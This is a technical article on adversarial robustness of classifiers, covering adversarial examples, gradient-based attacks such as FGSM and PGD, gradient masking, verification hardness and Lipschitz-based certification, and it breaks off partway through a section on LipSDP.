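# Adversarial robustness of classifiers to small perturbations of continuous inputs

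## What it means for a classifier to be robust at an input

A classifier assigns an input one of a fixed set of labels, such as a digit for a scanned image, or "grant" or "refuse" for a loan application. It is adversarially robust at a given input if the label stays the same under every small change to that input, including changes chosen to cause an error. Many classifiers that do well on ordinary data lack this property. A change too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one, and finding such a change takes fairly little computation.

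Two groups discovered the problem independently in 2013. One of them, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), approached it from computer security in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented at a conference that year. They treated evading a trained classifier as an optimisation problem in which the attacker starts from a malicious sample and lowers the classifier's score for "malicious" step by step, while keeping the total change under a limit. Their main test case was malware in PDF files, with features that count keywords. Adding as few as 5 to 10 keywords almost always got a malicious file past a linear classifier.

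Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. An adversarial example is an input, found by search, that is close to a correctly classified one but that the classifier gets wrong. For a given image, the researchers searched for the smallest change that would make the network give it a chosen wrong label. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale where black to white is 1) reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, some sixteen times as large and enough to make the digits hardly readable, still left 51% of the images correctly classified. The harmful changes are therefore small, but random noise is very unlikely to produce them.

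### Scores, margins and the decision boundary

Suppose a lender describes each applicant by two features, income $x_1$ and debt $x_2$, both in tens of thousands of dollars. Every applicant is then a point on a sheet of graph paper. The classifier computes a score for each class, $F_{\text{grant}}(x)$ and $F_{\text{refuse}}(x)$, and picks the class with the higher score. The margin is the top score minus a rival's. For applicants who get the loan, let it be

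$$f(x) = F_{\text{grant}}(x) - F_{\text{refuse}}(x) = 3x_1 - 4x_2 - 5.$$

An applicant with an income of 60,000 dollars and a debt of 30,000 sits at the point (6, 3), where the margin is 1, and gets the loan. The decision boundary is the set of points where the margin is zero. Here it is a straight line across the paper, with approvals on one side and refusals on the other. (With more than two classes there is one margin for each rival, and the decision stands as long as all of them stay positive.)

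The gradient of the margin, $\nabla f$, is the vector of its partial derivatives, here (3, −4). It points in the direction in which the margin rises fastest, so the smallest change that loses the loan is in the opposite direction, towards less income and more debt. The shortest route from (6, 3) to the boundary has length 0.2, which corresponds to 1,200 dollars less income and 1,600 dollars more debt.

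Neural networks do not have straight boundaries. Subtracting $(x_2-3)^2$ from the lender's margin shows the effect of curvature. The margin and its gradient at (6, 3) stay the same, but the gradient now changes as debt moves away from 3. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, measures how fast it changes. Its eigenvalues measure the margin's curvature along particular directions, here −2 along debt and 0 along income. If only debt grows, an estimate from the gradient at the applicant's point is that another 2,500 dollars would flip the decision, but the true figure is about 2,361. The gap is small because the curvature is mild, but in general an estimate from the gradient at a single point can overstate the distance to the boundary and make the classifier seem more robust than it is.

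A large margin also does not imply a large distance to the decision boundary. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on provably robust networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) plot the margin of a ResNet-56, an ordinary image classifier, around one photograph. The margin is 10.2 at the photograph and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. Robustness depends on the size of the margin relative to how quickly it can fall.

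### Measuring the size of a change

A perturbation is a vector δ added to the continuous features of one input, and a norm measures its size. Most work uses the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry, so a limit of ε in this norm allows every feature to move by up to ε at once. On the lender's graph paper, the points within ε of an applicant form a disc under ℓ2 and a square under ℓ∞. The two norms differ little in two dimensions, but the difference can be large when there are many features. In an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, a shift of ε in every pixel has an ℓ∞ size of ε and an ℓ2 size of 28ε, so a radius is hard to interpret without knowing which norm it uses.

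Each norm has a dual norm, which applies to gradients. The dual norm of a gradient $g$ is the largest first-order change that a perturbation of size one can cause:

$$\|g\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\|\le 1} g\cdot\delta.$$

For ℓ2, the worst perturbation lies along the gradient, and the dual norm is also ℓ2. For ℓ∞, the worst perturbation changes every feature by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that lowers the margin, so the effects add up and the dual norm is ℓ1, the sum of absolute values. In general, ℓp and ℓq are dual when $1/p + 1/q = 1$. If the margin is linear, the distance to the boundary is exactly $f(x)/\|\nabla f\|_*$. For the applicant at (6, 3), this distance is 1/5 in ℓ2 and 1/7 in ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ distance corresponds to income falling and debt rising by about 1,430 dollars each.

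The units matter as much as the norm. If the lender records income in single dollars and leaves debt in tens of thousands, the weight on income becomes 0.0003 and every applicant gets the same decision as before. But an ℓ2 disc of radius 0.2, which used to include incomes up to 2,000 dollars away, now includes only those within 20 cents. The nearest point of the boundary is now 0.25 away, and nearly all of that distance is along the debt axis. At a radius of 0.22, the classifier therefore fails the robustness test for this applicant in the old units but passes it in the new ones.

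Measuring the size of a perturbation requires a common scale for the input's features, which is easy to overlook with images because all pixels already share one. Biggio and colleagues divided pixel values by 255 for their digit experiments and capped the total change in grey level. For PDF files, they capped the number of added keywords and allowed counts only to rise, since removing an object tends to corrupt a file. They argue that the distance should reflect the effort a manipulation requires of the attacker, and so should be specific to each application. An applicant's income, debt and years in a job have no obvious common scale, so somebody has to decide how many dollars are equivalent to one month of employment before the mathematics can be applied.

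Using a derivative assumes that features can change by arbitrarily small amounts, which is not true of a feature like occupation. A program can code "teacher" as 0 and "nurse" as 1 and differentiate the score between them, but the values in between correspond to no occupation. Keyword counts are ordered but must be whole numbers, and Biggio and colleagues found that a gradient search over them passes through points that no real file can occupy. They instead moved to the feasible neighbour whose change best aligned with the gradient. Text needs a different kind of distance, and Brau and colleagues cite work that certifies text classifiers against a number of edits. If a feature has only a few values, one can evaluate the classifier at each of them instead of using derivatives.

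### Robust, certifiable, correct, and accurate under attack

A classifier is robust at an input $x$ with radius ε if it makes the same decision for $x$ and for every input within distance ε of $x$, measured in the chosen norm. The largest such radius is the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary.

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation smaller than a stated radius, called the certified radius, changes the decision at $x$. The certified radius can be far below the true distance, since a valid proof need not establish the largest radius that is safe. Robustness is a property of the classifier, while certifiability depends on what somebody can compute about it, and Brau and colleagues stress that the two are logically independent. A network trained on heavily altered data may be very hard to fool even though there is no practical way to prove it. The lender's linear classifier, by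 contrast, has a distance formula that certifies every applicant exactly, but it is hardly robust for an applicant whose margin is 0.001, where the certified radius is 2 dollars.

Neither property guarantees that a decision is correct. If the applicant at (6, 3) will default, a certificate shows only that similar applicants will get the loan too. A classifier can be confident and provably robust at an input where it is wrong. Certifying correctness would require the true answer at the time of the decision, which no current method provides.

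Researchers therefore count correctness and stability together. The robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of inputs that the classifier both labels correctly and treats robustly at that radius; at ε = 0 it is ordinary accuracy. Since computing it exactly is rarely practical, published results report two substitutes. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which it has a certified radius of at least ε. Accuracy under attack is the share that it still gets right after known attacks have searched within ε for a change that flips the decision. On any given test set,

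$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

The left side can miss robust inputs because the proof was too weak, while the right side can include fragile inputs because the search was too weak. A large gap alone does not show whether the proof or the search needs to be stronger.

Biggio and colleagues found in their PDF experiments that a weak attack can make a classifier look more robust than it is. Neural networks at first seemed much more robust than the other classifiers. Far from the boundary, however, the networks' score was almost flat, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stopped after a few steps. When the search was also steered towards regions full of legitimate files, it evaded the networks much more often. Since then, defences have repeatedly looked strong until somebody improved or merely retuned the attack.

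Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy only if the proofs are sound, including the computer arithmetic used in them, and software errors can make them unsound. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference implementation of one certifier. In one demonstration, the program certified a digit classifier as robust on 98.42% of test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded more often than that figure allows.

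### Why exact answers are expensive

A complete verifier takes a classifier, an input and a radius, and either proves that the classifier is robust at that input within that radius or returns a counterexample. With a fast complete verifier, one could quickly approximate the distance from the input to the decision boundary by binary search over the radius. No known complete verifier for neural networks is fast in every case, and there are strong reasons to expect that none exists.

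Most of the theory concerns networks of ReLUs, units that output $\max(0, z)$ for an input $z$. Each unit is either on, passing $z$ through, or off, giving zero. When the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function on a region with flat sides. If the perturbations form an ℓ∞ box, a linear program can quickly check whether that region contains a point where the margin reaches zero. But $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ combinations of states to check. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a verifier that splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to, and used it on 45 prototype networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which is tiny by the standards of image recognition.

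Katz and colleagues also argued that the underlying problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is easy to check, but no known algorithm finds one in reasonable time on every instance. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the proof. For example, the proof relied on guessing a counterexample but did not show that the counterexample could be written with a reasonable number of digits. They repaired this gap by guessing the on/off pattern of the units instead and using a linear program to find the input. They confirmed that the problem is NP-complete and showed that it is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

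*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows why deciding robustness is difficult. Its construction starts with a logical formula of $m$ clauses, each satisfied when at least one of its three true-or-false conditions holds. Deciding whether some assignment satisfies every clause is a classic NP-complete problem. Wurm builds a small ReLU network $M$ with one input per variable. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, $M$ outputs the number of satisfied clauses; at any other point, it outputs no more than it does at the 0/1 point to which that input rounds. When every input is ½, it outputs zero. A classifier with margin $m - \tfrac12 - M(x)$ therefore has a positive margin at this central point, and an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ½ can flip its decision exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. An algorithm that could always decide robustness quickly could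 also quickly decide whether such formulas are satisfiable.

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so deciding whether there is none is co-NP-complete. Wurm shows that checking counterfactual fairness (whether a person and a version of them with, say, a different sex get the same decision) is also co-NP-complete.

These are worst-case results, and trained networks might be easier to verify. However, the hardness does not depend on a few rare coincidences among the weights. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) lets an adversary choose a network and then adds a little random noise to every weight. No exact verifier can run in polynomial time on average over the noise for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are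 hard to verify. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), plain enumeration is also close to the best possible in how its running time grows with the input dimension, which is a problem for high-dimensional inputs such as images.

Most current work on verification uses incomplete methods, which can return "unknown". A bound on how fast the margin can fall, or on how fast its gradient can change, gives a radius that is certainly safe but often much smaller than the largest safe radius.

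## How a small change in the input flips the decision

### Thousands of tiny changes add up

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, three for each pixel. Suppose a classifier's margin on such images is linear, $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the worst perturbation moves every input by ε in the direction that lowers the margin. The margin then falls by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

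If the weights average 0.01 in absolute value and ε is 8/255 (eight of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image), the margin falls by 8/255 × 3,072 × 0.01, or about 0.96. If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, most of the effects cancel. With weights of equal size, the margin then typically changes by 8/255 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. Both perturbations alter every input by the same amount, but the first has about 55 (√3,072) times the effect of the second. The ratio is somewhat smaller when the weights are unequal. A random pattern has less than a one in ten million chance of producing even a tenth of the worst-case effect, which is why heavy random noise does much less harm than a faint but well-chosen change.

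Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) were the first to explain adversarial examples this way, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. For a fixed limit ε, the possible change in the score grows in proportion to the number of inputs. They tested the worst-case perturbation on a logistic regression, a purely linear classifier, that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. At ε = 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, the error rate rose to 99%.

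A large number of inputs doesn't alone make a classifier vulnerable to small perturbations, because the margin is also a sum over all the inputs and can grow as fast as the perturbation's effect. In the example above, an image with a margin of 0.5 changes class at an ε of about 4/255, and one with a margin of 5 changes at about 42/255.

For a nonlinear score, the gradient takes the place of the weights. When δ is small,

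$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta,$$

and the largest first-order fall in the margin is $\varepsilon\|\nabla f(x)\|_1$, an estimate that curvature makes less accurate as δ grows.

### How attacks search for the change

Most attacks work with the loss $L$, the quantity that training minimises, which is large when the scores fit the true label badly. With two classes, the loss rises whenever the margin falls. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method takes a single step:

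$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss once, changes every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result to valid pixel values. At ε = 0.25, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of MNIST digits altered this way and assigned an average probability of 97.6% to its wrong answers.

The one-step attack relies on the gradient at the starting point, so it can move a feature in the wrong direction. Suppose that near some input the margin is $1 - 2\delta_1 - 0.2\delta_2 + 3\delta_1\delta_2$, and that each feature may move by up to 0.6. At the start, raising either feature lowers the margin, so the attack raises both by 0.6. The margin there is 0.76, and the decision does not change. But once the first feature has risen a little, the product term means that lowering the second feature reduces the margin, which an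 attacker can detect by recomputing the gradient.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) does so by repeating a smaller step of size α:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t))\big).$$

Here Π moves any point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ limit, it clips each feature to within ε of its original value. For an ℓ2 limit, the attack step usually follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. With steps of 0.2, the attack on the two-feature margin moves to (0.2, 0.2), then (0.4, 0), then (0.6, −0.2), where the margin is −0.52 and the decision has flipped.

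PGD can still get stuck at a point where no small step helps, so attackers usually run it from a random starting point and often from several. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran it from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but they could not rule out a rare, isolated point with a far higher loss.

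The amount of searching an attack does considerably affects the reported accuracy. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It classified 87.3% of the unaltered test images correctly. At ε = 8/255, the same network's accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

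Both attacks need a fixed ε and show only whether they found an error within it. A minimal-perturbation attack instead looks for the smallest change that causes an error. One simple version moves to where the boundary would be if the margin were linear, recomputes the gradient there and repeats. For the applicant at (6, 3) and the lender's curved margin from the previous section, the first step lands at (5.88, 3.16), slightly past the boundary. The second step returns to a boundary point 0.195 from the applicant, which matches the true distance to three decimals. Carlini and Wagner's attack, a common benchmark, uses gradient descent to minimize the size of the perturbation plus a penalty for leaving the label unchanged.

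On a neural network, either kind of search may find a part of the boundary that is not the nearest. The length it finds is therefore an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, while a certified radius is a lower bound. Shrinking a successful one-step perturbation also gives an upper bound, but often a looser one, because, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out, that search covers only a single line.

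### When the gradient hides the problem

All of these attacks need a useful gradient, and a classifier can lack one without being robust. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 leaves every decision the same. But for a correctly classified image whose margin was 1, the probability of the wrong class becomes about $e^{-1000}$. The computer rounds this to zero, so the gradient of the loss is also zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the network appears perfectly robust until someone attacks the margin instead of the loss.

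Researchers call this gradient masking. It happened by accident in the PDF classifiers whose flat scores stopped Biggio and colleagues' early attacks, but many later defences masked gradients by design. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The designers of all nine had claimed, without proof, that their defences would withstand attackers with full knowledge of the network. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, reducing accuracy to 5% or less for five of the seven.

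They used a different technique for each kind of masking:

- Some defences pass the image through a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding. The attacker runs the real step when computing the scores but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the step changes the image only slightly, the approximation can simply be "output equals input".
- Others transform the image at random, so that a gradient from one draw is mostly noise. The attacker averages gradients over many draws.
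- Others run a long loop of computations before classifying, which makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in variables that bypass the loop.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an evaluation is measuring gradient masking. Something is wrong if a one-step attack beats an iterative one, if attacks without access to the gradient beat attacks with it, or if random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed. The attack's success rate should rise with ε and reach 100% when the perturbation has no limit, since an attacker who can replace the whole image can always get a wrong answer.

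PGD remains the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). Many papers on image classifiers also report AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks. One of these uses no gradients, which makes simple gradient masking easier to catch. Testing against a fixed set is only a minimum, because the defences of 2018 survived the standard attacks of their day but failed against attacks written specifically for them. A credible evaluation of a new defence therefore includes an attack designed around how that defence works.

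### Why ordinary training leaves classifiers so exposed

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to linearity. Designers choose units such as ReLUs because nearly linear networks are easier to train, but in a nearly linear function of thousands of inputs, many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the output. As evidence, they pointed out that an attack derived by treating the network as linear works very well. They also argued that linearity explains transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one network to fool others trained separately.

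*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption by computing the exact linear pieces of a network along a line through an input. An image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and the attack direction crossed more pieces than a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation, which seems too strong because a path made of many short pieces can still be nearly straight. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, a one-step attack lowered accuracy by about three quarters as much as a twenty-step attack, so linearity explained much of the damage, at least for that network. Linearity does not explain why training produces gradients so large relative to the margins.

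Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that adversarial examples arise from the data. They define a feature as any function $\phi$ of the input that returns a number. With labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of $y\,\phi(x)$ is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive after an adversary perturbs every input to make $y\,\phi(x+\delta)$ as small as possible. Some features are useful but not robust. Classifiers learn to use them because ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, and an attacker can then reverse their correlation with the label through changes that people do not see.

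"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether adversarial perturbations carry real information about the classes. The researchers gave each CIFAR-10 training image a random new label and perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. To a person, the resulting images look mislabelled. A picture of a dog might be labelled "ship", for example. A new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of the original, correctly labelled test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. In a harder version, every image of one class received the same wrong label, so the visible content of the pictures pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy on the original test set was still 43.7%. These results would be hard to explain if the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network.

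The experiment shows that such features exist but, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, not that every adversarial example uses them. They cite examples built by Nakkiran that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns almost nothing. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common each type is. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and recorded how far each adversarial example moved the copies' average output, relative to the usual gap between the two classes. An example that moved it by less than a tenth of that gap was probably exploiting a flaw specific to the attacked network, which they call a bug. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, such examples made up 39.6% of successful attacks at ε = 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

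On this evidence, bugs matter mainly for very small perturbations, and non-robust features account for nearly all successful attacks at the sizes most papers report. However, the copies share an architecture and a training method, so the measure would wrongly count a flaw common to all networks of that kind as a feature of the data.

Crawford and colleagues also found that the two weaknesses respond differently to training. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that still fit the data when slightly altered, cut the share of bugs at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%. But the average ℓ2 perturbation needed to manipulate features of the data stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for a network trained on attacks.

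Researchers also disagree about whether robust features are enough to make a network robust. Ilyas and colleagues built a second dataset containing mainly the features that a robust network used, and ordinary training on it gave some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, accuracy under attack was 42.2% at a perturbation size of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% at 8/255 for the robust network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) had taken a similar gap as a sign that robust features are not enough. Crawford and colleagues instead found that the new network had still learned fragile features from the filtered images. This fits the argument in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) that some fragile features are entangled with the robust ones. If so, filtering images cannot fully separate them.

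Researchers have used the geometry of high-dimensional spaces to prove several theorems showing that every classifier has adversarial examples. In high dimensions, almost all the volume of a region lies close to its edge. For example, in a ball of radius 1 with 3,072 dimensions, the points at least 0.01 from the surface fill only about four parts in $10^{14}$ of the volume. If the inputs of a class are spread evenly over the region that a classifier assigns to it, nearly all of them are therefore close to the decision boundary.

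*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) shows that whether a robust classifier exists depends on how the data are spread. If a classifier is correct and robust at ℓ2 radius ε on all but a share δ of inputs, then at least one class must have a share $1-\delta$ of its inputs inside a set of volume at most $Ce^{-n\varepsilon}$, where $n$ is the input dimension and $C$ is the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class. A robust classifier therefore requires concentrated data. Concentration alone is not enough, since two classes could be concentrated in the same place. But if each class is concentrated on its own small set, and few of its inputs lie within 2ε of another class's set, a robust classifier exists.

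People recognise photographs fairly robustly, which suggests that natural images are concentrated in this way and that the pessimistic theorems do not apply to them. But Pal and colleagues' result does not show how to find the robust classifier. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple case in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training produces one that is accurate but fragile. If the same is true of images, concentration makes robustness possible, and reliance on non-robust features explains why ordinary training does not achieve it.

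### Attacks on tables of mixed features

The attacks above assume that every input is a number on a common scale and can change independently of the others. Records about people violate all of these assumptions. Besides the problems with units and categories described earlier, some fields, such as an applicant's past defaults, cannot change, and others depend on each other. If a lender's file contains income, debt and the ratio between them, an attack that changes income must also recompute the ratio, or the record will be impossible. A realistic attack therefore has to search over categories as well as follow gradients, and correct or reject inconsistent records.

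Rivas and Frank (2026) used a simpler set-up in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*. Their classifiers predicted whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, using six numerical and seven categorical fields from Adult, a standard dataset with 45,222 complete records. They encoded the categorical fields as 96 columns of zeros and ones and let PGD change only the numerical fields, which they had divided by their standard deviations. The attack took ten steps from one random start and kept each field within the range seen in training.

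At ε = 0.3, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on high and low earners) fell from 76.5% to 64.1% for a logistic regression and from 78.3% to 62.8% for a small neural network. The adding-up effect explains little of this drop, because with six movable fields, the worst perturbation of a linear score is at most √6, or about 2.4, times as strong as a typical random one. But each field can move a long way. If ages have a standard deviation of 13 years, the limit allows a change of about four years. Capital gains are zero for most people and very large for a few, so the same limit can amount to thousands of dollars.

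Dividing by the standard deviation puts the fields on a common scale, but that scale doesn't reflect how hard each field is to change. One of the six fields is a survey weight, which describes the sampling rather than the person. Another is a numerical code for education, which Adult also records as a category, so the attack can raise the number while the category stays the same. Such impossible records make the classifiers look more fragile than they would be against real applicants. Freezing the categories makes the classifiers look more robust, since some people could change their occupation. Accuracy under this attack is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on accuracy against realistic changes. Rivas and Frank present their results as a controlled study, not as a measure of real-world robustness.

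## Certifying a prediction with a bound on the gradient

A certificate proves that no perturbation smaller than its radius changes the prediction, which a failed attack cannot do. The simplest kind needs only the margin at the input and a limit on how fast the margin can fall as the input changes. Hein and Andriushchenko proved the basic theorem in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) and used it to guarantee the robustness of individual predictions.

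### From a gradient bound to a safe radius

Take an input $x$ with a positive margin $f(x)$, and any perturbation δ. Move in a straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$, so that a fraction $t$ of the way along, the input is $x+t\delta$. There the margin changes at the rate $\nabla f(x+t\delta)\cdot\delta$. Adding up these changes over the whole line gives

$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) + \int_0^1 \nabla f(x+t\delta)\cdot\delta\,dt.$$

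By the definition of the dual norm, the term inside the integral can never be lower than $-\|\nabla f\|_*\|\delta\|$. If the dual norm of the gradient never exceeds $L$ along the line, then

$$f(x+\delta) \ge f(x) - L\|\delta\|.$$

The right side is positive whenever $\|\delta\| < f(x)/L$, so $f(x)/L$ is a certified radius. With more than two classes, one repeats the calculation for each rival class and takes the smallest result.

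For example, if the margin is 1 and the norm of its gradient never exceeds 5, the certified radius is 1/5 = 0.2. The lender's linear classifier has these values for the applicant at (6, 3), and the radius is exactly the distance to the boundary, as it is for every linear classifier. The proof assumes a smooth margin, but the bound also holds for ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear, if $L$ is the maximum change in the margin per unit of distance.

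The bound $L$ on the gradient has to hold only where the perturbation can reach, so Hein and Andriushchenko choose a ball of radius $R$ around the input and bound the gradient inside it by $L_R$. The certified radius is then the smaller of $R$ and $f(x)/L_R$. Increasing $R$ raises the first of these but may lower the second, because a larger ball can include steeper parts of the margin, so the best $R$ is neither very small nor very large.

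The gradient of the lender's curved margin, which subtracts $(x_2-3)^2$ from the linear one, grows without limit as debt rises, so no finite $L$ holds everywhere and a global bound cannot certify any radius. Within a distance $R$ of the applicant, however, the norm of the gradient is at most $\sqrt{9+(4+2R)^2}$. At $R = 0.188$ this bound is about 5.31, and 1/5.31 is again 0.188. The certified radius is therefore 0.188, slightly less than the true distance to the boundary, 0.195.

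Hein and Andriushchenko argue that local bounds are especially suited to good classifiers. An ideal robust classifier would have nearly constant scores across large regions, with sharp transitions between classes. Those transitions would determine the global $L$, which would apply even to inputs far from any of them. However, a global bound needs to be computed only once per network, after which each certificate takes little more computation than running the classifier.

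### Where the √2 comes from

Many methods bound how far the whole vector of scores can move, instead of bounding each margin separately. Suppose that $L$ is such a bound in the ℓ2 norm, so that a perturbation of size ε moves the score vector by at most $L\varepsilon$. The margin shrinks if the top score falls by some amount $a$, and also if a rival's score rises by some amount $b$. Since $a^2+b^2$ cannot exceed $(L\varepsilon)^2$, the sum $a+b$ is largest when the two are equal, at $L\varepsilon/\sqrt2$ each. The margin can then fall by $\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$, and the certified radius is

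$$\frac{F_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}F_j(x)}{\sqrt2\,L},$$

where $y$ is the predicted class. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved this version. Brau and colleagues give the general form for ℓp norms, in which $2^{1/q}$ replaces √2 and $1/p+1/q=1$. In ℓ∞ the factor is 2, because both scores can move by the full amount at once.

The √2 can make the certified distance smaller than the true distance, depending on how the margin is divided between the scores. If the lender's two scores are $f/2$ and $-f/2$, they change by equal amounts in opposite directions. The score vector's $L$ is then $5/\sqrt2$, and the formula gives the exact distance of 0.2. If the scores are $f$ and 0, the decisions are the same, but $L$ is 5 and the formula gives only 0.141. Tsuzuku and colleagues avoid this loss with a second version, which bounds $L$ for the network up to its last layer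 and multiplies that bound by the length of the difference between the two classes' final weight vectors.

### Bounding L in a trained network

A network applies simple functions in sequence, so it stretches distances by at most the product of the functions' maximum stretch factors. In ℓ2, multiplying by a matrix $W$ stretches distances by at most the spectral norm of $W$, its largest singular value. A ReLU never increases a distance, and adding a bias leaves distances unchanged. The product of the spectral norms is therefore a valid $L$ for the score vector.

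The product of the layers' norms is often much larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. According to Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, published comparisons have found it too large by factors from 100 to more than $10^{20}$. One reason is that the layers may stretch different directions. If one layer triples only the first coordinate and the next triples only the second, the product of the norms is 9, but no vector grows more than threefold. Another reason is that the product ignores which ReLUs can be active at the same time. Kuang and colleagues give the example of $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(1000x)$ followed by $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y)$. The product bound is a million, but $y$ is never negative, so $z$ is always zero and the true constant is 0.

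Tsuzuku and colleagues measured where the looseness arises in a small image network with ordinary training. Its median certified radius was 0.012, while a minimal-perturbation attack typically needed a change of size 0.97, about 80 times as large. They split this gap into three factors:

- Using the product of layer bounds instead of the true global constant accounted for a factor of 39.9.
- Using the global constant instead of a local one accounted for 1.13.
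- The remaining 1.82 arose because the margin did not fall at its greatest rate all the way to the boundary the attack found.

Nobody could compute the true constants, so the researchers substituted the largest gradients found by a search. This probably overstates the first factor, but that factor is so much larger than the others that the product must be the main problem in this network. In a network trained to have a large margin relative to its $L$, the three factors were only 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15, and the median certified radius was 1.02. The same formula can be nearly useless for one network and fairly tight for another, which is why many researchers design networks to have a small $L$ from the start.

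We can tighten the bound for an existing network by working out which units a perturbation can switch on or off. Suppose a ReLU's input is 3 and its weight vector has length 2. A perturbation of ℓ2 size at most 1 can change that input by at most 2, so the unit stays on throughout the ball of radius 1. If its input were −3, it would stay off. Only units whose input range includes zero are uncertain. Hein and Andriushchenko applied this idea to networks with one hidden layer and a smooth version of the ReLU. They wrote the squared norm of the margin's gradient as a sum over pairs of hidden units, and bounded each term using the largest or smallest slopes the two units could have inside the ball. Their local bounds were up to 8 times smaller than the global ones.

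Deeper networks require more tracking, because uncertainty in one layer widens the ranges of possible values in the next. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes Fast-Lip, which tracks activation patterns through a deep ReLU network, and exact methods that encode every unit's on/off state in an integer program. The exact methods give the true local Lipschitz constant, but only for small networks. Kuang and colleagues point out that for large balls, so many units could be either on or off that tracking them reveals little.

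**Semidefinite programs.** Another approach keeps the bound global but uses the fact that a ReLU's output never decreases as its input increases. For example, bounding each term of $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ separately gives a slope of at most 3 + 2 = 5 in absolute value. But the first term's slope is between 0 and 3, and the slope subtracted from it is between 0 and 2. They partly cancel when both units are on, and the total slope lies between −2 and 3, which lowers the bound from 5 to 3.

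LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies this idea to a whole network. For two inputs, let $\Delta z_i$ be the difference in what unit $i$ receives and $\Delta\sigma_i$ the difference in its output. For a ReLU,

$$\Delta\sigma_i(\Delta\sigma_i-\Delta z_i)\le 0,$$

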